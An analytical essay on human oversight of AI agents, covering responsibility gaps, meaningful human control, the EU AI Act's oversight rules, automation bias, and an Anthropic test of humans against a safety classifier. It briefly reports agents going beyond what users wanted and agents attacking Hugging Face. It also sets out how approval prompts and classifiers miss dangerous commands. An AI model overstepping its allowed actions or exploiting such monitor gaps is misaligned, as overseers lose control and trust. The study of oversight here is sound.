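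A broad choice can still be a real one. Voters choose a party on a few general promises and leave nearly everything else to it, but they can compare the results with what they wanted and vote differently next time. Similarly, an owner who tells an agent to "run the shop well" still has a real choice if the agent shows him options he can tell apart, such as higher profits or fewer complaints, and he can change his mind later. If he would accept anything the agent proposed, his agreement adds nothing. This could be tested by occasionally showing him a plan that conflicts with his stated aims and seeing whether he objects.

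*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers agents that could settle conflicts between values by adjusting their own objectives. It warns that objectives that change would be harder to track. It also suggests that people may want to reserve some of these trade-offs for themselves even if agents could make them. This second point is about authority. Predicting perfectly what the owner would choose doesn't by itself give an agent the right to make the choice, just as knowing how someone will vote doesn't entitle you to vote for them.

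### Answering for the outcome

A different argument starts from what should happen when something goes wrong:

1. When an agent harms someone, a person should answer for it by explaining it, accepting blame or paying.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what she could control.
3. So a person has to keep enough control over what agents do.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias explains why keeping that control may be difficult. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, its user is responsible, but if it explodes, its manufacturer is. A machine that learns during use doesn't fit this scheme, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, the manufacturer of an elevator that adapts to traffic in the building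 could not have foreseen that it would leave an executive waiting for half an hour and make him miss an important meeting.

Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. He rejects the remedy of having an expert check every decision the machines make, because people build many of them for places that have no expert or for work that is too fast for one.

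The gap could also arise with an AI agent. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to restock phone chargers as cheaply as possible. It finds a new supplier, reads that the chargers have no safety certificate, and buys 500. One overheats and sets fire to a customer's kitchen. The owner didn't know about the certificate, and the agent's developers had never heard of the supplier. By Matthias's reasoning, it may be unfair to blame either the owner or the developers for this particular purchase.

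In a debate that began with autonomous weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out what control would have to involve to close the gap. They give two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- Tracing: one can trace what the system does to the moral understanding of at least one person who designs or uses it.

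*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends on whether the system's behaviour would change with people's reasons and intentions. Tracking doesn't require anyone to operate the system. One could test for it in the charger case by giving the agent the same task with other suppliers, some with certificates and some without, and seeing whether that affected what it bought. Tracing depends on what somebody understood about the agent beforehand.

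| Version of the purchase | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores missing certificates, and nobody knows this | Fails | Fails |
| The agent ignores missing certificates, and the owner knows but leaves it running | Fails | Met, by the owner |
| The agent checks certificates and the owner understands its limits, but the supplier forged this one | Met | Met |
| The agent checks certificates, but nobody has thought about how its purchases could cause harm | Met, at least for certificates | Fails |

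In the second version, the owner is clearly to blame even though the agent isn't under meaningful control. In the third, the agent is under meaningful control, but the harm still happens.

None of this depends on the owner's approval. Suppose the harness had shown him a message about 500 chargers for €1,900, and he had clicked "yes". The agent would have been no more responsive to the customer's safety, and the owner would not have understood the agent any better. In the third version, both conditions hold even if he approved nothing.

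It is less clear whose reasons an agent should track, since the owner wants cheap chargers and the customer wants safe ones. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, points out that applying the condition requires establishing whose moral reasons, and which ones, are relevant. This is another decision about what people want, so an agent won't settle it by getting better at purchasing.

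The best objection to the argument is that a person can answer for an outcome without controlling it. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, and in many places dog owners have to pay for bites they couldn't have predicted. The shop or its insurer could compensate the customer even if nobody had approved the purchase. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

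Responsibility involves more than compensation, since the customer may also want to know why the shop sold her an unsafe charger. The owner can explain or apologise for letting the agent buy from unknown suppliers, because he controlled that decision. Matthias allows something similar when he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without proper warnings. So the need for someone to answer for an agent's actions supports having a responsible person behind every agent, but doesn't require that person to approve each action.

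### Being able to stop it

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give a safety argument for keeping people in control:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. A fully autonomous agent could override the limits that people set.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would justify this.
4. So developers should build only agents over which people keep some control.

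Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face reviewed AI products and research, and considered how agents at five levels affect fourteen values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the output determines which path the program takes, which tools it uses or whether it continues. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code.

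One of their examples is an agent with access to its user's bank account. It can shop for her, but it could also empty the account. They wrote in 2025 that companies were holding back agents that could buy things on their own, though by early 2026 some agents were trading cryptocurrency. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

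*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that it opposes only full autonomy, not autonomous AI under responsible human oversight. Where full autonomy begins therefore matters, but Mitchell and colleagues define it inconsistently. Their text defines it as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but the top level in their table includes any agent that creates and executes new code, which ordinary coding agents do every day. By the narrower definition, a coding agent in a closed test environment would be acceptable as long as the limits held, which they did not for the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later.

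An agent just short of full autonomy may provide nearly all the benefits of a fully autonomous one, but this claim is also open to doubt. Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements to support it, and they find in their own analysis that assistance, efficiency and relevance can improve as autonomy increases. They also mention the hope that a general AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control over that too.

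A person who can stop the system when it is wrong can also stop it when it is right, and if the system does better than she does, she will often be unable to tell which it is. The false alarm doesn't resolve this problem, because those computers were worse at the task than the people who corrected them.

One reply is that stopping a run usually costs far less than a disaster. Suppose one in 10,000 runs would cause a loss of €1 million, and the person would stop only 10% of such runs. She would save an average of €100,000 per 10,000 runs. If she also stopped 100 good runs by mistake, at €100 each, those mistakes would cost €10,000. Leaving her wages aside, she would be worth having even though about 999 in 1,000 of her interventions were mistakes.

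This reply fails if stopping is dangerous, as it might be halfway through an operation or while an aircraft is landing. It also depends on her being able to recognise at least some disasters in time.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Broadly, these are systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or policing, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The agent that repairs invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that screened job applicants probably would.

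Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
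- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

The last requirement partly addresses the problem of dangerous stops. Under Article 14, a person doesn't generally have to approve each action, and oversight should be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

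These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products under Annex I. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

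The stated reasons for the delay included late technical standards and unfinished arrangements for national supervision, not any improvement in AI. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit the oversight duty and some others for products covered by other EU laws that give at least as much protection. The law therefore doesn't show whether the person makes a difference, because a duty can remain after a system has stopped benefiting from oversight, and lawmakers can repeal it while people are still catching serious errors.

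### Whether the required person controls anything

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. They also expect her to take over when the machine fails. The job is likely to be hardest then, and she will have had little recent practice. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

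Automation bias makes this worse. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, gives several examples. Drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers, and students in a simulated emergency followed a robot away from the fire exits. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. According to the column, people often trust machines even after a warning, so an overseer who is aware of automation bias, as called for in Article 14, may still be subject to it.

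Coding agents' approval requests provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. How users respond to unsafe commands matters more than the overall rate.

To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals give this breakdown:

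| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had needed to approve each command, 110 dangerous commands would have got through instead of the 116 that auto mode allowed. So a typical tester would have added a little safety, but would have had to answer every request. The share that testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

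Anthropic sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode the default, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable. The testers were also working on unfamiliar code they had no stake in, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her own shop's invoices. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic admitted then that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

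In most of the classifier's mistakes that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, Claude might try to overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier might treat the request as permission. Even a system that is much better than people at spotting danger may not be able to tell what a particular person has authorised.

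A person who has little control over a system may still be blamed for what it does. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, she writes that the person may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities". If the owner had clicked "yes" to the chargers, the agent's developers could point to his approval. That approval would have made him easier to blame without giving him any more control, which is a reason not to treat approvals as proof of responsibility.

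Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies can therefore make things worse by giving faulty algorithms an appearance of safety and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works. By that standard, Anthropic's experiment is evidence against relying on routine approvals, but not against giving people a different role.

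### Limits set in advance

A person can oversee an agent without approving each action. She can monitor it as it runs and step in, as experienced Claude Code users seem to do when they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. She can also decide beforehand what the agent may do and when it must ask.

The owner could tell the purchasing agent to buy only certified electrical goods, spend no more than €500 at a time and ask before using a new supplier. Setting these limits would take him only a few minutes, and any of them could have prevented the harmful purchase. He would also have to think about what might go wrong, which does more for tracing than clicking "yes" to a hundred orders. The limits would work best if the harness or the bank enforced them, since the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt.

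Auto mode works partly this way. Users and companies can add rules about what it must never allow. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. A person then gets a few requests that the classifier has already marked as unusual, instead of hundreds of routine ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

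Regulators could also set limits. Boddy and Joseph propose testing agents before release and limiting their agency according to the field they work in, with a ceiling that no developer may exceed. Insurers could charge more for agents with greater agency. These ideas depend on measuring agency reliably, which Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown is possible.

People can also set bad limits. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules, which is probably safer, but the company is then overriding what users chose. Most users will presumably keep auto mode's default limits, so Anthropic will have decided much of what their agents may do.

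Nobody can write a specific limit for a problem that nobody has foreseen, such as the choice of rounding rule. A general instruction to ask before changing what customers pay would have covered it if the agent had recognised that a difference of one cent counts as a change.

Someone who monitors an agent that rarely fails has the same trouble staying attentive as Bainbridge's operators. Airlines address this partly by teaching pilots how automation can fail and having them occasionally fly by hand. A shop could similarly plant an uncertified charger among the agent's options from time to time and check whether the agent, the limits or the owner stops the order.
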